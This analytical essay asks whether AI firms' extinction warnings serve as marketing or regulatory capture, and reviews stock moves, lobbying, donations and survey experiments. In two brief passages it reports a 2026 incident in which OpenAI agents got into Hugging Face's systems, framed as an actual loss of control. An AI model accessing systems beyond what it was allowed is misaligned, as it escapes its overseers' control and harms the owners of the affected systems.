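Here β measures how strongly the share usually moves with the market. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent on the morning when Amodei announced the training delay. If the market rose 1 percent and β was 1.5, the abnormal return was 6.5 points. If the abnormal return has a standard deviation of 4 points on ordinary days, a move of at least 6.5 points in either direction would happen by chance on about one day in ten, so a single morning proves little. The figures for the market, β and the standard deviation are invented. Good estimates would be hard to get, because Anthropic had published its prospectus only five weeks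 earlier and its shares had little trading history. A researcher would need many separate warnings, preferably ones that came without other news.

A survey experiment would be enough to test the warnings' effect on customers. Managers who buy software would all read the same description of a model, half would also read its maker's warning about extinction, and everyone would say how much they would pay for the model. The experiment would be cheap and more informative than the commentary so far.

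The warnings may affect investors more than customers. A company choosing a model can try it on its own work for a week, and after that the developer's views on human extinction add almost nothing to what the company knows about the model's quality. Investors are paying for models that don't exist yet, so they can't test them. Bender told KQED that AI is the only technology people are expected to judge by promises of what it will do later, and investors do have to judge it that way. A warning about future models could well affect how powerful investors expect those models to be, though it should also affect what lawsuits and bans they expect.

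### Effects on regulation

Even if the warnings sell products, they could still lead to more regulation. Critics have to explain why a government would regulate an industry less if it believed the industry might kill everyone.

Scherer argues that politicians who accept the industry's story about imminent transformation end up debating policy on the industry's terms. His main example is Senator Bernie Sanders, who has warned of mass job losses and told the Senate that superintelligent AI could threaten the human race. But Scherer also mentions that Sanders supports a moratorium on building data centers, and few policies would be less welcome to the industry. Scherer may be right that belief in the transformation distracts politicians from the risk of a financial crash, but his example doesn't show that it makes them lenient toward the industry.

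In July 2026, AI agents developed by OpenAI got onto the internet to examine datasets held by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Luccioni and LaCroix object that talk of "rogue" and "autonomous" agents made a company's security failure look like a quirk of the machine, when ordinary cybersecurity and product safety law could have dealt with it. They think protesters who treat AI as a single menacing agent make the same mistake, which is close to Vinsel's original complaint. The language does carry this danger, but the law can still hold companies responsible. Courts have long held keepers of tigers and other dangerous wild animals liable for the harm the animals do, because nobody can fully control them. A legislature could treat the makers of autonomous software the same way.

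In September 2026 the British politician Darren Jones called for an international treaty on superintelligence, whether or not the warnings were marketing. City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push* quotes his letter to the secretaries-general of the United Nations and the OECD, which noted that some people feared "the end of humanity" and others saw "marketing hype". "Either way," he wrote, "governments must now step in". One letter shows little about governments in general, but it shows that suspicion of the companies' motives and support for regulation can coexist. Warnings might also weaken regulation by distracting from present harms or by leading to rules written to suit the largest companies, and neither effect depends on whether the warnings work as advertising.

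### Who the sales pitch is for

Some critics on the left think the whole argument about hype is a mistake. In their 2025 essay *Deflating "Hype" Won't Save Us*, Blix and Glimmer define hype as a promise that an AI tool can do something it can't. They agree that there is plenty of it and that Bender and Hanna are right to call it advertising. But they argue that the advertising is aimed at investors and at employers who would like to replace workers with software, and that it sounds like a threat to the workers.

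An employer who can plausibly threaten to replace a worker with software gains bargaining power and can lower her wages, even if the software does her job worse than she does. Blix and Glimmer compare AI to fast fashion and IKEA furniture, which took over large markets by being cheap and good enough. A critic who proves that the software makes mistakes mainly helps investors by warning them to be careful with their money.

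Their other main example is the US State Department's use of AI to search social media for foreign students whose visas it might cancel. The system will certainly flag the wrong people, but if the aim is to frighten students into silence, errors help because no student can be sure of being safe. If the software were perfectly accurate, there would be no hype to criticize, but the policy would remain. Blix and Glimmer conclude that critics should ask what political project a tool serves before asking whether it works, though they admit they don't know which words would be more useful than "hype".

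Vinsel would agree with part of this, since he also wanted critics to begin with the people who are suffering. He would probably disagree that the question of whether a technology works can wait. The answer often matters a great deal to the people Blix and Glimmer want to help. A union negotiating over AI needs to know whether the employer's threat is a bluff, and a defendant misidentified by facial recognition needs a lawyer who can show how often the software is wrong. But Blix and Glimmer's criticism has become more relevant since 2025 as the models have improved, because a campaign based on the claim that AI doesn't work offers little to a programmer whose employer has just found it effective.

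## The case that the warnings serve the largest companies

A warning could make a company money, even if it won no customers, by leading to rules that rivals couldn't afford to obey. People who suspect this accept that the warnings build support for regulation, but they think the support goes to rules that suit the largest companies. A survey in which a warning increased voters' support for regulation would fit both this view and the view that the warnings do good. Telling the two apart requires looking at which rules the companies ask for and how those rules would affect competitors.

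Economists call this regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules that govern it to serve itself and not the public. In George Stigler's classic 1971 account, small, organized groups lobby legislators for rules that benefit them. Bruce Yandle added that such groups often have high-minded allies. His example was the ban on Sunday alcohol sales in parts of the United States, which Baptists wanted for moral reasons and bootleggers wanted because it closed their legal competitors for a day.

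The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, notes that these alliances need not be cynical. The same person can sincerely support a regulation and profit from it. If Amodei truly fears AI and would also profit from a licensing law, his record of sincerity does not rebut the charge that the law would protect his company.

### From a warning to a barrier

The process is supposed to begin with a frightened public that demands protection. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that lawmakers who respond in haste may expose the public to capture, because they know they don't understand the technology and turn for help to the dominant companies, which do. The companies recommend licenses or mandatory tests. Most of the cost of these is fixed, meaning that it doesn't depend on how much a company sells, so it weighs most on small companies:

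compliance burden = fixed cost / revenue

Suppose, using invented figures, that a license costs $20 million a year in testers, auditors and lawyers. That would be 0.1 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year, but 40 percent for one that takes in $50 million, which would probably close or never start. The large company might be glad to pay, because if the license kept out a competitor that would have taken 1 percent of its sales, the company would keep $200 million in revenue for $20 million in costs.

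If the law exempts companies with revenue below $500 million, the small company pays nothing, and the smallest company that has to comply pays 4 percent of its revenue. The same license then gives small companies a slight advantage, at least until their revenue reaches the threshold. Whether a rule protects the largest companies can therefore depend on an exemption threshold that few voters will hear about.

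The last step in the argument concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. Once developers publish a model this way, they cannot monitor its users or switch it off, as they could if it ran only on their own servers. A law that required such control would in practice ban open-weight models, removing some of the cheapest competition that OpenAI and Anthropic face.

Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes the positions the companies took in the summer of 2026, after Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, reached frontier-level performance. Amodei called for mandatory safety testing but not for a ban. He also wanted tighter controls on chips and on distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, because both were helping Chinese developers. Someone who feared the misuse of these models would ask for such controls, but so would someone who feared competition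 from their low prices, so the request is poor evidence of motive. OpenAI and Google, which also sell closed models, signed a letter organized by Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia in support of open weights. A general letter commits its signers to little, but it would be odd for a company trying to frighten governments into banning open-weight models to sign one.

### Who makes the charge

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's terms to AI in June 2023, a few weeks after Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency. According to SiliconANGLE (2023), he called the people spreading a moral panic about AI "Baptists" and those taking advantage of it "Bootleggers".

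That October Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of "massive corporate lobbying" and of attempting "a regulatory capture of the AI industry", according to Futurism. Anthropic later reported an AI-driven cyberattack that it said had needed almost no human oversight, and a US senator responded by calling for tougher rules. LeCun then accused companies like Anthropic of using questionable studies to stoke fear and shut out open models, The Decoder reports.

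The charge became a government position on October 14, 2025, when David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) also quotes him blaming the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said hurt startups. By August 2026 Sacks had left that job but was still making the argument. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he predicted any AI agency would make models wait for approval while China's developers continued without such constraints.

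Critics on the left also warn of regulatory capture, but they mostly fear that it will produce too little regulation, or rules about the wrong things, whereas Andreessen and Sacks fear too much regulation. These critics worry more about who gets to define the problem than about the cost of a license. Oxford Political Review's *Private Sector Firms Are Telling the Stories* (2025) objects that governments treat technology companies as impartial experts, and that this sidelines critical voices when officials consult on new rules. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) summarizes a related complaint among researchers who study present harms, that talk of extinction distracts regulators and helps the companies recruit.

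### What experts told Wei and colleagues

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture as industry influence producing a policy that goes against the public interest. By this definition, a law that lobbyists have made feeble counts as capture, but a license that favors large companies does not if it protects the public well enough to be worth having.

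In January and February 2024, the researchers held 17 interviews with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. They didn't approach anyone working for a company that develops general-purpose models. They showed the interviewees a list of ways companies influence policy, later refined to 15, and asked which ones mattered in AI.

Interviewees in 15 of the 17 sessions named agenda-setting, or steering policymakers toward some problems and solutions and away from others. Advocacy, such as lobbying and private dinners, came up in 13 sessions, the funding and promotion of academics in 10, and the selective release of information in 9. In 7 sessions, interviewees were concerned about executives' status, saying that officials defer to their technical reputations and that some politicians want to be seen with "the cool tech CEO".

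A warning of extinction could plausibly contribute to regulatory capture through agenda-setting and status, since the executive who announces a danger is an obvious person to consult about it. But most of the agenda-setting the interviewees described involved arguments against regulation, such as the claim that it would make the United States lose an arms race with China. Most interviewees worried that capture would lead to weak rules or none.

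Only three interviewees discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two doubted that it was happening. One thought companies had no reason to build barriers because they had not yet made money from AI. That is no longer true. Kahn cites a Bloomberg report that Anthropic's annualized revenue was $65 billion by August 2026. The other said that barriers to entry were irrelevant "when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs". This is a much better argument, since the hypothetical $20 million license would add only 2 percent to the cost of such a run. But it applies only at the frontier. The license would be a significant expense for a company that trains small models cheaply, if the law covered that company.

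A former congressional staffer suggested a subtler motive. Large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that only their competitors would have to spend money to catch up.

In seventeen interviews from early 2024, people whose job was to watch the industry's influence mostly saw it pushing against rules, soon after its leaders signed the extinction statement. The interviews can't establish how companies behave now, and the counts partly reflect the list the researchers supplied.

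### "Narrative capture"

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) looked for capture in news reports. Seven experts met weekly for ten months and, drawing on earlier research, listed 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying and bribery to "hyping technologies". The team then applied the list to 100 articles. It drew 25 at random from a collection the experts had made, and 75 from Reuters coverage around the negotiations over the European Union's AI Act and the global AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France.

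Birhane and colleagues found 249 instances of the mechanisms. The largest group concerned what they call narrative capture, in which the industry's account of regulation comes to dominate public debate and officials adopt it. Forty-nine of the articles contained stories of this kind, which the team sorted into 11 recurring narratives. The most common, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 percent of all the articles, followed by complaints about red tape in 15 percent. Others appealed to national interest or competitiveness, or proposed that the industry regulate itself.

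None of the 11 is about extinction. If the industry captured regulators mainly by frightening the public, that fear would probably appear somewhere in 100 articles about AI policy, but the narratives found there are nearly all reassurance or complaint. This evidence is suggestive but far from conclusive. The Reuters articles end in March 2025, before Sacks made his charge, and the annotators recorded only narratives they thought served to justify capture, so they would not have counted a warning they took at face value.

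The labels also involved a lot of judgment. Two people read each of the 100 articles. Before discussing their answers, they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 articles and had none in common for 35. They then discussed their differences, resolved what they could, and dropped any labels they couldn't agree on. The researchers say they did not measure how much capture occurs or whether the mechanisms change any law.

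### What the companies did when there was a bill

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to adopt safety plans and would have let the state sue them over catastrophes. OpenAI opposed it in August 2024, fifteen months after Altman asked the Senate for licensing. The company argued that the federal government should make such rules and that the bill would slow innovation. The second argument is the most common narrative on Birhane and colleagues' list. Google and Meta also opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

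After Anthropic asked for amendments, the legislature dropped a proposed state agency for frontier models and limited the state's power to sue before harm had occurred. Amodei then wrote that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its costs. So the company that Sacks accuses of wanting too much regulation helped weaken the best-known state bill.

The large companies' response to SB 1047 does not look like an attempt to keep out smaller competitors. The bill applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, which exempted almost every startup. A company that wanted to burden small competitors would have complained that the bill covered too few developers, but the large companies complained that it was too strict.

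Anthropic supported New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53. The California law, which passed in 2025, puts its heaviest duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The investor Gavin Baker had criticized Amodei on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. In a reply that Kahn quotes, Amodei referred to thresholds like these and wrote that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow frontier companies down and give smaller competitors an advantage.

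The former staffer's suspicion fits SB 53 better than Sacks's does. Anthropic was already publishing its safety framework, which the law now requires, so complying took little new work for Anthropic and more for less careful companies. But the competitors at a disadvantage were other very large developers, not the startups Sacks says he is defending. The public also seems to have little reason to object to a law that makes careless companies copy a careful one, unless the careful company's own practices are inadequate.

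In Europe, OpenAI lobbied officials not to classify its general-purpose models as high-risk under the AI Act, a label that brings strict legal duties. Wei and colleagues' interviewees described other attempts to weaken the act by widening its exemption for open-source models and raising the computing-power threshold above which a model counts as advanced. They also mentioned Mistral, a French startup that sent a former government minister to lobby for a provision that would exempt it. Small companies also seek favorable rules, usually exemptions.

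The companies' public requests became more demanding in 2026. By July, Axios reported, Hassabis, Altman and Amodei had all proposed outside testing of frontier models before release. Axios pointed out that their companies already had the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process, while startups and open-source developers would find it much harder. This is the best current evidence for the capture view, but it is a prediction, because no American law yet requires a license to build an AI model. When Washington improvised restrictions that summer, it applied them to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

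### Where the political money went

Political donations are a useful test of the companies' motives because they cost more than statements. If the companies were using fear to obtain regulation, they should be funding candidates who would regulate them.

In February 2026, Anthropic pledged $20 million to Public First, a group that backs candidates who favor AI safety rules (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety*, 2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the company stipulated that its money could not go to elections, and that Amodei personally gave $1 million to the group's network of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on campaigns.

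OpenAI is one of the leading "bootleggers" in LeCun's account, but its president, Greg Brockman, is financing the same campaign as Andreessen, who coined the accusation. Brockman is one of the main donors to Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that began in August 2025. Bloomberg's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) reports that Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz had each given it $12.5 million by January. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the network's purpose as blocking state AI rules and punishing the lawmakers who push them. Brockman's donations are his own and not OpenAI's, but the company has also asked Congress to override state laws on catastrophic risk.

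The two networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries, by Sledge's count, including $21.3 million on one candidate, Alex Bores, who had written New York's RAISE Act. He lost in June. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) quotes him as saying the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". The money was fairly evenly divided at that point. Fortune (2026) cites a tally of $22 million from groups that favor lighter rules and nearly $28 million from groups that favor stricter ones.

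Meta, whose leaders did not sign the extinction statement, has its own committees. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an online tracker, lists two of them, which have $65 million between them and have spent almost none of it. Across the industry, Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in gifts from AI companies and leading figures to super PACs and to groups that don't disclose their donors. Some of this money pays for efforts to pass stricter rules, but the center argues that it drowns out the public whichever policy it supports.

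The spending may not have achieved much. Sledge found that only 5 percent of the AI groups' direct expenditures had gone to contested general election races. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans the groups backed lost in November.

The donations suggest two different strategies, not one industry using fear to capture its regulators. Anthropic donates to support regulation that it could easily comply with, so it can still be accused of seeking capture. Brockman and OpenAI's investors donate to prevent state regulation. That would count as capture under Wei and colleagues' definition if it left the public with weak rules, but extinction warnings make opposition to regulation harder to defend.

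### Accusations of capture as a way to block rules

The people who make the accusation have interests of their own. TIME reports that Andreessen's firm invested in 18 AI startups during 2022 and in ten or more others the following year. Sacks is a venture capitalist. LeCun first made the charge while working for Meta, which relied on openly released models, according to The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown*. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of companies and investors who make self-serving accusations of capture, citing statements by Andreessen and LeCun among their examples.

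Some writers use the term "reverse regulatory capture" for when an industry defeats a rule by persuading people that it wants the rule. The tactic could work especially well on people who distrust corporations, because they would normally support strict rules but are also the quickest to believe that a rule is a corporate trick. For example, a voter who opposes mandatory testing because Anthropic favors it is doing what Leading the Future's donors would like.

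Andreessen could profit from the accusation and still be right. The same skepticism should apply to companies that ask for rules and companies that oppose them, and it's more useful to read their proposals than to guess at their motives. Some advantage for large companies is tolerable if the rule does enough good. Kahn compares AI with restaurants, where big chains find it easier to comply with food safety law, yet San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants and diners are better off with the law. Frontier AI is a harder case because it already has so few competitors, although that has far more to do with the cost of training than with regulation.

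On this reading, the proposal most exposed to capture may be Hassabis's, which Sacks wasn't attacking. Hassabis wants a standards body that the industry pays for and the government oversees, modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. Wei and colleagues list the capture of private standards bodies and auditors as a separate mechanism, because companies can fund them, staff their committees and befriend their inspectors. Amodei's plan for a federal agency that could block a release would give companies less control. Axios reports that Hassabis's proposal won rare public praise from across the industry, including Altman, Musk and the chief executive of Microsoft.

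## Do extinction warnings raise support for regulation?

People who hope that industry warnings will lead to good laws and people who fear laws written for the largest companies both assume that frightened voters want more regulation. Researchers have tested this assumption by giving people different texts about AI and comparing their answers. In the most direct test, Americans who read an article about catastrophic risks from AI supported regulation more than Americans who read no article. But when campaigners and researchers compared extinction with jobs and other subjects as ways of getting people to act, extinction came last. Both findings can be right, because a warning can be more effective than no message but less effective than a message about another subject.

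### Fearful and hopeful warnings

*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, by Johanna Roniger, describes an experiment she ran for a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford. She randomly divided 1,200 Americans into four groups. One group read no article, and the other three each read a different version of an article warning that AI was advancing rapidly and might cause a catastrophe, through either deliberate misuse or loss of control. The fearful version covered only the dangers, the hopeful version emphasized promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed version began with fear and ended with hope.

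The fearful article raised people's estimates of the risk most, followed by the mixed one. Roniger asked people to rate the extinction risk from 1 to 7. Readers of the fearful article were a third as likely as the comparison group to choose 1, and 9 percent of them chose 7, compared with 2 percent of the comparison group.

She also asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. All three articles raised support relative to the comparison group. The hopeful one raised it most, but the differences between the articles were not statistically significant, so they don't show that hope works better than fear. With about 300 people in each group, a difference between two groups has to reach a *d* of roughly 0.16 to be significant. The measured effect of each article was significant, so it was presumably at least that large.

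Roniger asked her readers what they had felt, and those who reported more fear were more supportive of regulation. She thinks the hopeful article did well for other reasons, mainly that its readers found it more credible and were more confident that regulation would work. Her explanation is plausible but less certain than her main result, because she randomized which article people read but only measured their feelings. People who already want AI regulated may well report more fear after reading anything about it.

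The fearful article had a clearer advantage when she asked about a six-month pause in some AI development, raising support the most. Readers who felt hopeful were less inclined to support a pause, which makes sense because someone who has just read that safety work is going well has less reason to want one. Both the fearful and the hopeful article also made people slightly more likely to say they would read more about the risks or bring them up in conversation.

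Roniger acknowledged her study's weaknesses and wrote that she found it hard to make solid recommendations from it alone. She tested many outcomes without firm hypotheses, so some of the smaller results are likely flukes. She also used only one article for each emotion, and as a commenter pointed out, any other difference between the articles could have produced the same results.

### Threat and efficacy

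A fear appeal is a message that tries to persuade people by describing a threat. Psychologists have studied fear appeals since the 1950s, mostly in health campaigns. In an influential 1992 theory, the communication scholar Kim Witte proposed that people who receive a fear appeal first judge how bad the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems minor, they ignore the message. If it seems serious, they judge what Witte called efficacy, meaning whether the recommended response would work and whether they could carry it out. People who think they can do something about the threat tend to do it, while others try to get rid of the fear instead, by avoiding the subject, denying the danger or resenting the person who raised it.

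A 2015 meta-analysis by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled 127 papers and found that fear appeals had an average effect of about 0.29 on attitudes, intentions and behavior. Fear appeals worked better when they included a statement about efficacy, and the meta-analysis found no circumstances in which they backfired. This is some reason to doubt that fear by itself turns people against regulation.

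AI is a harder case than smoking, though. A smoker can throw away her cigarettes, but a voter can only support a policy to make AI safer. Telling a pollster that she supports it requires only believing that the policy would work, while going to a protest also requires believing that her own effort would help bring it about. A warning could therefore raise approval of regulation without leading anyone to act. Roniger's hopeful article comes closest to testing this theory, but an experiment would have to describe the same danger to all readers and change only what they learn about the remedy.

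By this theory, the 2023 extinction statement was a poor fear appeal because it described the worst possible threat and offered no remedy. Amodei's June 2026 essay gave readers something specific to support.

### Articles about everyday harms

In May 2024, researchers surveyed about 3,000 Americans on their views of AI. Some had read only a one-sentence definition of AI, while others had also read a mock news article of about 400 words on either its benefits or its harms. The article on harms covered dangers such as surveillance and students who never learn to write, but not extinction.

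On seven-point scales, the negative article lowered support for developing AI by 0.67 points and raised the perceived importance of federal regulation by 0.21, about a third as much. The positive article raised support for development by 0.24 and had no detectable effect on views of regulation. Views of regulation may have changed less because of the ceiling effect, and people may also think that AI needs rules whether or not it turns out well.

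The estimates are probably somewhat too high. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but they had no equivalent way to remove careless people from the comparison group. This may be why each article group was about a third smaller than the comparison group. If people who skim are less interested in AI or harder to persuade, the groups were no longer alike.

Heinrich and Witko (2025), in *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, tested whether threats to jobs make people want regulation. Some respondents got information about technology's effect on routine, repetitive work, others about its effect on white-collar work, and a placebo group got neither. People who learned that their own kind of job was at risk responded only modestly on average, less than Heinrich and Witko expected, although people who knew more about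 technology responded strongly to the information about AI. Jobs are the subject that campaigners most often recommend in place of extinction, but news about jobs doesn't reliably raise support for regulation much either.

### Whether arguments change beliefs

A warning might increase belief in the danger more than support for regulation. AI Impacts, the research group that ran the surveys of AI researchers, tested eleven short texts on the American public, presenting each as an argument that AI might threaten humanity. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* calls the exercise "small and scrappy". Respondents estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause extinction or something close to it, before and after reading one of the texts.

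In the main round, which had 500 respondents, 65 percent gave the same answer both times, 20 percent raised it and 15 percent lowered it. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points. The way the question was asked had a far larger effect, since people gave much lower answers when they chose from ranges that included "less than 1 percent".

In an earlier round, the researchers had printed counterarguments under each argument. Of the 40 participants, 21 lowered their estimates and only 7 raised them. When the researchers removed the counterarguments, estimates rose overall. The sample was very small, but a split of 21 to 7 is unlikely to be chance. It is a reason for caution about relying on experiments with one-sided texts, because in public an extinction warning quickly draws a reply from someone like LeCun.

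The argument that many experts take the risk seriously did worst. Company leaders make this argument whenever they sign a joint statement. One good explanation, suggested by a commenter, is that the experts may have sounded reassuring, because the text gave 5 percent as an example of experts' estimates of the risk, while respondents' own estimates averaged 24 percent.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Greg Kestin and Nate Soares, reports that the median estimate of existential risk from AI rose from 50 to 70 percent among people surveyed at a Harvard event in March 2026. Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, before the audience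 asked questions. About 180 people attended, and 89 of them filled in the same survey before and after.

That figure makes the change look bigger than it was. Respondents chose from seven ranges, and the median moved from the middle of one range (40 to 60 percent) to the middle of the next. The mean rose by only 6 points, from about 51 to 57 percent, and 54 of the 89 people didn't change their answer. The 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject moved up by 12 points on average. Two of the ten self-described experts moved down and none moved up, but that is too few people to draw a conclusion from.

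The survey had no control group, the audience had chosen to hear a man argue that AI will kill everyone, and one of the two researchers was the speaker. Listeners may also have felt some pressure to report that a good talk had persuaded them. The survey had no question about regulation, and the nearest one was whether reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority. Since 93 percent had agreed beforehand, the rise to 96 percent is weak evidence that the event had an effect. The rise from 73 to 85 percent in the share who agreed strongly is better evidence. The effect also seems to have persisted despite Kestin's counterarguments, perhaps because Soares was there to answer them.

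Researchers get much larger numbers when they ask people directly whether a text changed their minds. *Effective AI Outreach* describes a pilot experiment in which participants spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risks. Afterwards, 79 percent said they were more concerned, and 80 percent said they were more supportive of federal regulation. In AI Impacts' poll, researchers compared each person's answers before and after, and only one in five gave a higher answer the second time. People are poor judges of whether they have been persuaded, and asking whether they have become more concerned encourages them to say yes.

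### Extinction against other messages

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested extinction against other subjects in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They work for the Seismic Foundation, the campaigning agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and they want the public to press governments over AI. They also think existential risk is real, so they had no obvious wish to see the subject of extinction do badly. But they argue in the paper for talking about everyday harms, and they present the test as validation of that approach.

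In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. They used a technique called maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Each person answered 15 questions, and each question displayed four of the messages and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. A simple version of the score is:

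score = (times chosen as most compelling − times chosen as least compelling) / times shown

Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk scored lowest. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored moderately well, especially among the oldest respondents and Trump voters, so people don't seem to reject every message about mass death.

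The score measures only people's preferences among these 18 messages. Every question produces one "most" and one "least", so the scores average zero across all the messages. Jobs would still have come first and existential risk last if all 18 messages had led people to contact their representatives, or if none had had any effect. Trippenbach and colleagues didn't include a comparison group that saw no message, ask about support for any law, or record whether anyone acted.

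Ratings of how compelling a message is may also be a poor guide to how well it persuades. One of the eleven texts in AI Impacts' poll was a dummy that argued only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. People rated it the third most compelling, even though it was the third worst at raising their estimates of the danger. Trippenbach and colleagues also learned from focus groups that people who worry about their jobs seldom think of political action, because they see retraining as their own responsibility. The winning theme may therefore be one that people care about deeply but don't act on politically.

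Their explanation for the poor showing of existential risk is that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and have trouble engaging with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. The test didn't measure any of these. Roniger's results also count against the claim about death, at least in its strong form. If frightened readers usually protected themselves by dismissing the danger, her fearful article should have increased the number who called the risk extremely low, but it cut that number by two thirds. The claim about personal experience seems more promising. Trippenbach and colleagues accept that *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, changed public opinion, and they say it succeeded because many viewers remembered the Second World War and all of them had seen pictures of Hiroshima.

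### A British experiment on willingness to act

The best evidence on action comes from Social Change Lab, a British group that researches protest movements. Its funding proposal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, described a plan to give people texts about different harms from AI, then measure both their intentions and their actions, such as signing a petition. The group ran the British experiment in March 2026 with 3,467 randomly assigned adults. It registered its plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards.

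*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), a post by a technology founder new to AI safety, reports that human extinction scored lowest on an index of willingness to act, at 14, compared with 100 for environmental harm, 58 for job losses and 38 for damage to relationships. More than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end of the study.

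The winner's score of exactly 100 suggests that the researchers scaled the index to the strongest harm. If so, 14 doesn't mean that 14 percent of people were willing to act, and the gap between extinction and the environment could be large or small in absolute terms. The petition figure covers everyone, so it doesn't show which text produced the signatures. Still, this is a stronger result than the MaxDiff ranking, because each group responded to what it had read instead of choosing among slogans. Extinction came last in both tests, but jobs won in the American test and came well behind the environment in the British one.

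The post argues that real events confirm the experiment. PauseAI, which campaigns on extinction risk, drew about 300 people to its biggest protest, in London in February 2026, while a petition against a data center in a small Pennsylvania town got more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. This comparison is unfair because signing a petition takes much less time than joining a march. But the town's residents also had a specific building to oppose and a good chance of winning, so Witte's theory would predict that they'd be easier to mobilize than people worried about superintelligence, even if both groups were equally afraid.

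### Why the results are compatible

Suppose, using invented figures, that 60 percent of people support mandatory testing after reading nothing, 64 percent after reading about extinction and 67 percent after reading about jobs. Roniger's design would show that the extinction text works, because it adds 4 points, while a comparison of messages would show that it fails, because it does 3 points worse than the jobs text. A campaign that can afford only one advertisement should choose jobs. But an extinction warning from someone who would otherwise have said nothing still adds 4 points, and that person may have nothing credible to say about jobs.

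The studies also measured different outcomes, and belief in the danger is only loosely connected to support for regulation. Roniger notes that Republicans already see more risk from AI but are less supportive of regulating it. In a 2023 poll by the research group Rethink Priorities, people who thought extinction more likely were also more likely to want a pause, but the link with support for a federal agency was too weak to be reliable. A warning that changes this belief may therefore have little effect on support for regulation, and people who reject the warning may want regulation anyway.

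Even people who accept the danger may not give it much weight. When Rethink Priorities asked Americans about the Center for AI Safety's statement, 59 percent agreed with it and 26 percent disagreed. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* found that the most common objection, mentioned by 36 percent of those who disagreed, was that other priorities were more important, with climate change coming up particularly often. Another expert signature wouldn't answer this objection, because it is about how much the risk matters compared with other problems.

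### A warning replaced by an incident

The consulting firm Engagious ran focus groups in July and August 2026 with conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to record their reactions to a script. The first script said that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned of them. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that liberals found this fairly convincing but conservatives did not. Both groups supported all six policies in the script, including federal testing and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

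For the second round, Engagious replaced the three executives with the story of how OpenAI agents had got into Hugging Face's systems that July. Most participants hadn't heard about it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the danger no longer seemed like conjecture to participants. Conservatives became "grudgingly" willing to accept regulation, though they preferred specific measures to the general idea of more regulation.

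These were focus groups with no random assignment, and Engagious changed other parts of the script at the same time, so the effect of the incident can't be isolated. For instance, it dropped the claim that AI makes people dumber, which had done badly, and admitted that the risks sound like science fiction. The result fits the idea that people need an example before they take an unfamiliar danger seriously. It also suggests that a message doesn't have to be about either extinction or everyday harms, because the most successful script started with jobs and children, moved on to an actual loss of control, and then came to catastrophe.

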